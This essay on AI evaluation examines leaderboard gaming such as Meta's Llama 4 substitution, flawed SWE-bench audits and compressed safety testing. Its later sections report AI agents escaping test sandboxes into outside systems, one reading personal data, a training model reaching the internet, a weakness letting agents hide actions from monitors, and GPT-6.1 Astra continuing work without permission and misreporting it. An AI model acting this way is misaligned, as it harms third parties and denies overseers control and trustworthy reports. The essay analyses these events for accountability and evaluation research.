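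Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4. The version of Llama 4 listed publicly there was different from the one people could download. Meta also had 16 private variants on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. On the main leaderboard, Google had ten, the small company Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Cohere had four, all for the study. The count covered a period when Meta was preparing a launch, so it may make Meta look unusual compared with companies that were between launches.

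The companies that tested most also collected more of the visitors' prompts. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Part of the difference came from how often the leaderboard showed each model. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for Reka was 3.3%.

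Those prompts are useful for training because visitors repeat one another. About 7% of the prompts in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the leaderboard. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard, with another AI model as judge. The model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time with no leaderboard data, 42.7% with 30% leaderboard data, and 49.9% with 70%. The improvement apparently did not extend to exam questions, since scores on the MMLU exam fell slightly, from 66.5% with no leaderboard data to 65.9% with 70%.

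The leaderboard also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its score from older prompts. In a simulation with four models, retiring one while the mix of prompts was changing altered the final ranking of all four.

### The operator's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes many of these points. LMArena says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer. It adds that large companies submit more variants because they build more, and that Cohere itself tested nine models before release in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also rejects the complaint that open models get little of the data, and gives their share as 40.9%. The paper's own estimates are close to that, at 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for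 fully open-source ones, or 38.6% in total.

The researchers and LMArena disagree more about how much private testing inflates a score. The paper describes its simulation in two ways, as showing a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and as showing a gain of about 50 points from 20. These figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than the 11 points of noise in Cohere's experiment. LMArena objects that the researchers picked the spread arbitrarily, and estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. This is lower than in Cohere's experiment, probably in large part because more votes reduce the noise. Inflation of 10 to 20 points is therefore more plausible than 100. If variants did differ enough to produce a 100-point gain, most of that gain would reflect a better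 model rather than noise.

Inflation fades as visitors cast new votes after the release, as LMArena also points out, but the company can announce its rank before those votes come in. LMArena promised that if a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. A company that tests exactly ten would avoid the label, although its expected inflation is about three-quarters of what it would be with 27.

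The operator objects that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed test with no human voters. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results closely track the leaderboard's, but that general correlation doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the leaderboard's data would gain as much with real voters. The experiment shows that the data are valuable, but not how many places a model would rise on the leaderboard by training on them.

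LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This answer disappointed Willison, because a company can still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and say nothing about the others. LMArena's best defence is that helping developers find their best model is useful. That holds to the extent that the top-scoring variant is better and didn't just score higher by chance, and that visitors vote for what users need. GPT-4o's success on the same leaderboard is a reason to doubt that visitors do.

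### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

A faulty benchmark can also mislead when every company reports its results fairly. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model gets a description of each problem and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them had serious flaws. One problem's hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

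OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. When given hints, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original fixes, sometimes word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed, so a model that solved only the others would score about 84%. By September 2026 the top score on one public leaderboard was 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). That score requires passing at least 67 of the 82 flawed problems. Some of these may have been very hard rather than flawed, and a strong model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. But part of the rise from 84% to 97% may well come from memorization, and a customer comparing two models in that range would learn little from their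 scores about which one programs better.

OpenAI had recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation too within five months. Frontier models' scores on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers counted 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

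Some flaws made the benchmark too hard, while others made it too easy because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. Models could also look up the answers. Researchers at Cursor, a maker of programming software, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successes. When they blocked both sources, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% (Hyrax, 2026). Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for a similar reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

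OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it could have a motive to discredit tests that no longer suit it. However, it published examples that others can check, and it reported memorised answers from its own model as well as its competitors'. OpenAI says it cares because it also uses such scores in safety decisions, where a score that is too high or too low could lead it to misjudge how dangerous a model is.

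### Safety results at launch

Developers are much less consistent about reporting safety results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of frontier models rarely report scores on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover areas such as fairness and security. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks the index tracks, according to a summary in Foxxe Labs' *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Exposes Critical Safety Reporting Gap*.

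That count understates what companies publish, because many safety results appear in a separate system card, a longer document about a model's tests and risks. But the details in system cards also vary. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. All three included several of the recommended details, but not consistently, and some details appeared in none of them. The paper names example questions as one of the weak areas. Companies may have a good reason to publish few of them, since a question about making a weapon can itself be dangerous.

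OpenAI's announcement for Astra is better than most, with six rows of results on alignment (whether the model does what people intend). Only one of the six includes a competitor's model, compared with 26 of the 34 rows on ability. Most of the six are internal tests, so outsiders can't repeat them. The system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, as Reuel and Hardy told Forlini.

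If a company leaves out a popular coding benchmark, readers may suspect that it did badly. Omitting a safety test that competitors don't report either is much less risky, so companies face little competitive pressure to report such tests. It is also unclear whether the tests measure safety at all. OpenAI did disclose one unflattering result, that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but it put this in the text of the announcement and not in the table.

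## Meta's Llama 4 and the pressure to rank well

Llama is Meta's family of language models, which outsiders can download and adapt. When Meta launched Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it advertised an LM Arena score that put its Maverick model in second place, behind Google's best model. The score came from a version of Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release, while the version people could download ranked 32nd.

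Many people now treat the episode as the standard example of a lab gaming a benchmark. Meta has admitted part of it. The evidence for other parts is weaker and comes from an anonymous post and a departing executive's comments to a newspaper.

### The pressure after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open model that it said could match ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. This was awkward for Meta, which had been the leading maker of open models. Within days Meta had set up four "war rooms" to respond, according to Fortune (2025), citing The Information. Two teams studied how DeepSeek trained and ran its models so cheaply, a third studied its training data, and the fourth considered how to restructure Meta's own models, according to The Decoder's summary of the report. Mathew Oldham, a director of AI infrastructure at Meta, had reportedly told colleagues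 that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform even the next Llama.

The Information attributed its account to two unnamed employees. Meta's spokesperson made the work sound more routine, saying that the company has regularly evaluated all competing models since it formed its generative AI group (Neowin's *Meta creates four 'war rooms' to unravel how DeepSeek is outperforming rivals*). Any company would study a competitor like DeepSeek, so it is more revealing that someone senior already doubted that Llama 4 would win.

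On an earnings call that week, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was "probably too early to really have a strong opinion" about what DeepSeek meant for Meta, Fortune reported. He also said that Llama 3 was supposed to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (Willison, 2025).

The goal "to lead" doesn't specify a measure, so the people working on Llama had to decide what would count as leading. A public ranking is an obvious candidate. Altman explicitly named LM Arena in his code red memo later that year, but the published accounts of Llama 4 don't quote anyone at Meta setting a target for that leaderboard.

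By early April, Meta had pushed back the release of Llama 4 at least twice, Kalley Huang reported in The Information, citing two people familiar with the matter. One reason was that the model had done worse on technical benchmarks than Meta had hoped, particularly in reasoning and mathematics. Meta also worried that Llama 4 was behind OpenAI's models at humanlike voice conversation.

### The launch and the score of 1417

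Huang's sources said Meta was aiming to release Llama 4 later in April. Her report appeared on a Friday, and Meta released two Llama 4 models the next day, according to *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4* (Jaiswal, 2025). Asked about the unusual Saturday release, Zuckerberg said that was when the models were ready. OpenAI has also released models on weekends, so the day alone is weak evidence of a rush.

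The two models were Scout and the larger Maverick. Meta also previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. The opening summary of Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credits Maverick with a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and adds in the same sentence that an "experimental chat version" scored 1417 on LM Arena. That put it above GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

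In that summary, only the words "experimental chat version" hinted that the score belonged to a different model. The leaderboard listed that model as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. If the digits are a date, Meta had this version ten days before the launch, so it had some time to decide how to describe it.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on LM Arena than elsewhere, even when they used the settings Meta recommended. On 8 April the operator published more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons for anyone to inspect. They showed the experimental version giving longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference", the operator wrote, in a statement that Willison reproduced. It added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it did much worse:

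| Version of Maverick | When | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Early April 2025 | 2nd |
| Experimental, after adjusting for style | Early April 2025 | 5th |
| Released | 12 April 2025 | 32nd |
| Released | Late April 2025 | 35th |

The first three ranks come from The Decoder (2025), and the last from an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The style adjustment is a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting. It lowered the experimental version by only three places, so most of that version's advantage came from something else. Its tone may have been more pleasant, which the correction would largely miss, or its answers may have been better.

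The fall of 30 places was less serious than it sounds, because scores in the middle of the leaderboard are close together. The Decoder pointed out that an older model, Qwen 2.5, ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, AiNews noted that the released Maverick ranked below GPT-4o, although Meta had claimed in its launch post that Maverick beat GPT-4o on a broad range of benchmarks.

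### The leaderboard's new rules

Meta does not seem to have broken a written rule. Despite its title, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* says that the benchmark's operator did not specifically forbid customised models. The operator complained that Meta's interpretation of the policy wasn't what it expected from a developer, and promised to update the policy.

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, in a version from around the middle of 2025, limited the leaderboard to publicly available models but did not yet require developers to confirm that the version they had tested early was the one they would release. The operator, now called Arena, says that under its April 2026 rules, a developer that wants its score listed at launch, before the model is available elsewhere, must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it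 has tested the public version. Under these rules, Meta would have had to release the conversational Maverick or submit the plain one.

Developers may still test several variants in private. Singh and colleagues counted 27 that Meta tested before Llama 4. Developers may also choose the standing instructions that a public model follows on the site, which gives them some control over its style. The simplest way to comply is to give everyone the version that visitors like best. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-4o three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, and had to withdraw the update because it was too flattering. Meta misled people about Maverick, but the model they downloaded was at least not the one tuned to win votes.

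### The admitted substitution

Meta confirmed that the Llama 4 model ranked on LM Arena was not the one it released. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a statement quoted by AiNews, that the ranked model was "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". Later that month, in Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", while the released version had no such tuning.

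People disagree about how bad this was. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the wording "sneaky" and the results "fake". He also thought Meta had slighted its community by not releasing the model behind its main marketing claim. "Fake" goes too far, since the results came from real visitors' votes for a model that existed. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the 1417 score as a marketing claim and keeps it separate from the benchmark tables in Meta's technical documentation, which seems about right.

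Meta's claim about cost is harder to defend than the score. Meta cited the experimental version's score in a sentence about performance for the money, which invited readers to combine that version's popularity with the released Maverick's running costs. Suppose the released Maverick answers a question in 300 tokens and the experimental version takes 600. At the same price per token, the experimental version's answer costs twice as much to generate.

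### LeCun's claim about other benchmarks

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for much of the previous decade, made a potentially more serious charge in a January 2026 Financial Times interview, as he was leaving to start his own company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying, "Results were fudged a little bit," and paraphrases him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve the numbers.

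LeCun may just have been describing what Meta had admitted nine months earlier. Meta used the conversational Maverick for LM Arena and, presumably, the ordinary one for the standard tests, which already meant different models for different benchmarks. Or he may have meant that Meta also switched versions among the standard tests, for example using one for mathematics and another for programming, and published the results as if a single model had achieved them all. That would be much worse, because the launch post's summary contains no hint of it.

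Independent tests of the released models provide a partial check on Meta's claims. Meta had said that Maverick beat GPT-4o and roughly matched DeepSeek's V3 model on reasoning and coding. On an Artificial Analysis index that combined seven standard tests, Maverick scored 49, later revised to 50, compared with 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for V3. The released model was a little weaker on this index than the launch post implied, but the discrepancy was much smaller than on LM Arena. If Meta had swapped versions freely, the gap would probably be larger, although an average of seven tests could hide one or two inflated scores.

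LeCun was probably repeating what colleagues told him, since he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He may also be biased, because he thinks language models are a dead end and his new company is betting on an alternative. But he was well placed to hear what had happened, and he was criticising a company where he had spent more than ten years. His remark makes some further manipulation plausible, but we can't tell from it which benchmarks were affected or by how much.

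### The claim about test data

The most serious accusation is that Meta trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. It came from an anonymous post that circulated just after the launch. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, publicly denied it, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that."

Al-Dahle had his reputation at stake, whereas an anonymous author risks nothing by being wrong. But he was responsible for the model, and an executive can sincerely deny something that people under him have done. His denial also doesn't rule out accidental contamination. Heise points out that developers train on huge amounts of text from the internet, where copies of many benchmark questions appear.

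Some critics thought Llama 4's poor results on unfamiliar tests supported the accusation. The most striking results came from Fiction.live, a site that tests models on long, complicated stories. With stories of 120,000 tokens, Maverick answered 28.1% of the questions correctly and Scout 15.6%, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, this test measures how well a model follows a long text, which most standard tests don't, so a model could fail it without having seen any standard test questions in advance. A better test of the accusation would compare Llama 4's results on published problems with its results on new problems of the same kind and difficulty.

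The Fiction.live results are more relevant to another number Meta advertised, the 10 million tokens that Scout could take in at once. Meta had trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on it to generalise to longer ones. Meta's evidence included a test of finding a single fact buried in a long text. A model must pass that test to handle long texts, but passing doesn't show that it can follow a plot, as Lambert also argued. Meta therefore seems to have promoted Scout with an impressive number that was weak evidence of the ability users cared about, and it didn't need a special version of the model to do so.

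The accusation about test data remains unproven. LeCun, who said that colleagues had fudged results, is not reported to have repeated the test-data accusation.

### Innocent explanations

Meta said it had been experimenting. Developers build many variants of their models, and LMArena defended their right to test them before release. Experimentation explains why Meta had a conversational version of Maverick, but not why it advertised that version's score in the opening lines of its announcement of a different version.

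Poor communication is a better explanation, and it is compatible with the operator's complaint that Meta "should have made it clearer". Meta put the word "experimental" in both the post and the name of the leaderboard entry, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to hide the substitution. But "experimental" could easily mean an early build of the same model, and the leaderboard entry did not warn visitors that its results didn't apply to the free download. Whoever wrote the sentence may have thought it disclosed enough, or may have hoped that few readers would ask. Outsiders can't tell which without internal messages.

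Al-Dahle offered a third explanation for the complaints about quality. Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready", he wrote, and the services that host them would need several days to get their software working. The early tests lend his explanation some support. Scout's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 36 to 43, with no change to the model, when the firm began to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A". Software faults may also have lowered the first Fiction.live results.

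But faults of this kind can't explain the gap on LM Arena. The released Maverick still ranked 35th in late April, after the hosts had had weeks to fix their software. When Patel asked about that rank, Zuckerberg said the released version hadn't been tuned for the leaderboard, and he didn't mention faults.

Experimentation and careless wording could explain most of what Meta has admitted, without any plan to deceive. Pressure to rank well could still matter, because pressure affects which mistakes people make. Careless wording alone is as likely to undersell a model as to oversell it, but Meta's wording made Maverick look like the second-best model in the world, just over two months after its chief executive said the goal for Llama 4 was to lead.

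### Who set the goal and who could refuse

The public record is clear that Zuckerberg wanted Llama 4 to lead, but much less clear on how his wish reached the people who chose the leaderboard version. LeCun blamed the model's failure partly on pressure from Zuckerberg to develop AI faster, according to Windows Central. He also told the Financial Times that his researchers had produced many new ideas, but that the product teams preferred safe, proven methods. The two complaints fit together, since a team with a deadline and a demanding boss has good reason to avoid anything that might not work.

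Someone on the launch team knew that the 1417 score came from a different version of the model, because the post mentions that version. It is unclear whether Zuckerberg knew beforehand. LeCun said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" afterwards and "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this". His staff may have surprised him, or he may have known what they were doing and been angry that it backfired. He may also have minded the weak model more than the misleading score.

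Schein listed leaders' reactions to crises among the main ways they teach a group its values, so what Meta's remaining engineers learned depends on why they believe Zuckerberg sidelined their colleagues. They will be more careful with the next result if they believe it was for misrepresenting one, but if they believe it was because Llama 4 lost, they have more reason than before to find a flattering number.

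It is also unknown whether anyone objected. An engineer could presumably have argued against using the score, or asked for a plainer description, but no published account describes such a conversation. LeCun's boast that nobody tells "a researcher like me" what to do is a poor guide to how freely an engineer could object, because few people on a launch team have his fame or could leave as easily to start a company. By May 2025, 11 of the 14 researchers behind the original Llama had left Meta, according to investingLive's *Meta delays rollout of flagship AI model amid internal performance concerns* (2025). Their departures can't be read as a protest against Llama 4, because the original dates from 2023 and they could have left for all sorts of reasons in the two years since.

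### Meta's change of metric

Zuckerberg told Patel that over the past year Meta had found that optimising too much for tests like LM Arena "led us astray" and had not produced the best product or the most usage. He called many benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and said that Meta's benchmark was now "user value in Meta AI", the assistant built into WhatsApp and Meta's other apps. Meta would judge this by what people report, what they say they want, and what they choose in practice.

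He had a good argument against LM Arena, but it seems inconsistent with a launch post from a few weeks earlier that put an LM Arena score in its opening summary. He also made the argument after his model had done badly there. Usage can mislead too, because people may return to a chatbot that flatters them, as with GPT-4o.

Patel objected that nobody could use Meta's new measure to compare its models with other companies' models. Zuckerberg replied that Meta might be able to run other models inside its own product. Even then, outsiders would have to trust Meta to report the result accurately. The public leaderboard, though it may be easy to game, let outsiders discover the substitution within three days.

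### Behemoth and the new laboratory

At launch, Meta called Behemoth one of the smartest language models in the world and said it outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Meta did not compare it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newer Google model that had just beaten Maverick on LM Arena. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Meta had used it as a "teacher" to improve the smaller models.

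Meta planned to release Behemoth in June 2025, then postponed it to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Nusca's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025). Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Citing the same report, investingLive added that executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team and were considering a reorganisation. Meta does not appear to have released Behemoth since. If it hasn't, outsiders have not been able to check the scores Meta announced for the model in April 2025.

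Meta reorganised its AI work that summer. In June it hired Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal, and put him in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It offered some researchers at rival companies as much as $100 million to join. LeCun, who now technically reported to Wang, called him inexperienced in research and said that Zuckerberg had in effect sidelined the whole generative AI organisation that built Llama 4.

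LeCun links this directly to the fudged results, but Meta had other reasons to start again. Llama 4 was late and had disappointed on reasoning before its launch, and Behemoth had problems unrelated to LM Arena. Zuckerberg would probably have made large changes even if Meta had never entered the experimental version.

### Goals for the 2026 models

Zuckerberg promised less for Meta's next models. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he told investors he expected the new division's first models to be "good", but that it mattered more that they would "show the rapid trajectory that we're on". A team can meet that goal without topping a leaderboard, which should ease the pressure on any single launch. He still expected Meta to push the frontier over the year, and it planned to spend more than ever.

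Meta delayed one of the new models, code-named Avocado, from the first quarter of 2026 to at least May, according to a New York Times report cited in *Meta delays rollout of new AI model code-named ‘Avocado’*. Meta had also delayed Llama 4, hoping for better scores, so the Avocado delay does not necessarily mean that the company has become more careful.

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in the family that replaced Llama, on 8 April 2026, Axios reported. After the Llama 4 episode, readers may want to check first whether each score Meta publishes for a Muse model belongs to the version people can use. Meta would now have to confirm this in writing to get an early listing on the leaderboard. For other tests, readers depend on Meta's footnotes or on outside testers such as Artificial Analysis.

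## Release dates and the time left for safety testing

Meta postponed Llama 4 at least twice, partly because of its benchmark scores. AI companies have been less willing to delay a launch to give safety testers more time. In 2024 and 2025, staff and outside experts repeatedly complained that leading developers rushed their safety testing or published the results late. In 2026, however, several companies paused training or held back a model, often after their models had escaped from test environments.

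### What testers need time for

Testers can't finish their work until they have something close to the final model. If the launch date is fixed, they get whatever time is left:

testing time = launch date − date the model is ready

Suppose a company plans to finish training a model on 1 March and launch it on 12 April, which leaves six weeks for testing. Training ends on 15 March instead, but the company keeps the launch date because it has already told its largest customers. The testers now have four weeks, a third less than planned, even though no one decided to cut their time.

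Part of the testing time goes to elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do when a skilled person tries hard to get the best out of it. A hurried tester will usually underestimate a dangerous ability. GPT-6 Astra looked much weaker on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a plain harness. Someone judging how well a model could attack a computer network might be misled in the same way if she had no time to try a better harness.

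Rare faults take many runs to find. If a model does something harmful in one task out of 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tasks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 95% for 3,000 tasks, 78% for 1,500 and 39% for 500. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic announced in July 2026 that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three outside organisations.

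Single runs are also getting longer. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that one early tester left Claude Opus 5.5 working unattended for more than 18 hours. With enough chips, a company can run thousands of such tasks at once, but each one still takes most of a day.

When testers find a fault and engineers repair it, the earlier test results no longer describe the model. To be equally confident about the repaired version, testers would need roughly another 3,000 tasks without a failure, plus some to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. Retesting comes last, so it is the step most likely to be cut when the release date is fixed.

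Outside reviewers can take longer still. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. By the time they reported their findings on 22 October, OpenAI had released one flagship model and cancelled the next. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

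### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4, at just over three months. If each lead lasted seven weeks, the lead would change three or four times while a company spent six months testing a model before launch.

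The index ranks models rather than companies, so some of those leads may have ended when a company overtook itself. But developers also release models more often than the lead changes. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, lists the dates for Anthropic's Opus line:

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Days since the previous one listed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 |
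| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 60 |

If testers had needed eight weeks for Opus 4.7, its replacement would have come out before they finished. An update may need less testing than a new model, since testers can reuse what they built for the previous one. But updates can also introduce problems, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did when it made the model too flattering.

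### Rushed tests and late reports in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched the original GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that some of the company's safety staff had felt pressure to hurry through a new procedure for testing catastrophic risks, to meet a launch date that leaders had already set. The staff fitted the tests into a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. The company replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The invitations suggest that the organisers didn't expect the tests to change the date, though any company might plan a party in advance.

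In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation makes it much quicker to repeat a known test, but it helps less in finding abilities that nobody has thought to test for, as those found two months into GPT-4 testing seem to have been.

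Other companies released models before publishing their safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, a short report on the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, which drew public criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August.

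Grok 4's model card came out six weeks after the launch, by which time a typical leading model has about a week left before another overtakes it. The delay doesn't prove that the testing was late or poor.

The evidence about GPT-5.2 is weaker. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, ten days after the "code red" memo. Executives overruled employees who apparently wanted more time to improve the model, which may not have meant making it safer. Simo told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its timing.

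In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, saying that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and couldn't take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released it in early August. The company has less reason to delay a new version of ChatGPT, because it can withdraw a faulty one within a day or so, as it did with GPT-4o.

### Schedules that gave way in 2026

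| Step | Trigger | Length | What the company released during or soon after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | The model's skill at finding security flaws | About four months, February to June | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| Anthropic suspends some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Its models had entered outside organisations' systems | Several weeks in the summer | Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
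| OpenAI pauses part of its reinforcement learning | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Muse Spark 1.3 was out by early September |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days | GPT-6 Astra was already out |
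| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | No new date announced at the time | GPT-6 Astra was already out |
| Anthropic delays its next model's pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, November to January | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Amodei says that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. Four months is more than twice the median stay at the top, so if the dates are right, this delay set its developer back more than any other in the table. Anthropic released two other models in the meantime, which must have reduced the loss.

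The summer suspensions followed accidents. In Anthropic's case, an outside firm's test environment mistakenly allowed internet access, and four Claude models entered real systems during exercises that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. One gained administrator access and read someone's personal information, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic investigated, blamed the faulty environment, and found no sign that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. In a post on 31 August, the company said its suspension lasted several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records the August pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses a reward signal.

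OpenAI's second pause began when a model in training, which was supposed to be working offline, exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

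Eleven days is short, but OpenAI used them for a cycle of testing and repair that a launch date tends to leave little time for. It also said it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while evading its monitors. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results itself.

Meta's delay is hard to assess. Zuckerberg mentioned it on 15 September while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model broke into another company during a misconfigured test, but that doesn't show that the break-in caused the delay.

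GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of test results stopping a launch. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but on 28 September the company confirmed that it wouldn't (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. It sometimes continued a project without asking permission, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done.

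Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a difficult task, but that a model that keeps going is also more likely to go where it shouldn't. In the multitask model, this would be a case of positive k, because work on persistence made it harder to keep the AI within its limits.

OpenAI cancelled the release a day before its developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. But it had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell. It also had a commercial reason to hold back an agent that misreports its work, because customers wouldn't want one. The case shows that a bad safety result can stop a release at OpenAI, but it would have been a harder test if customers had loved the model, as they loved the flattering GPT-4o.

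Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and Claude Opus 5.5

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace at which [they] improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in a way that could be catastrophic in a more capable model. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of more capable agents behaving this way could take over much of the internet.

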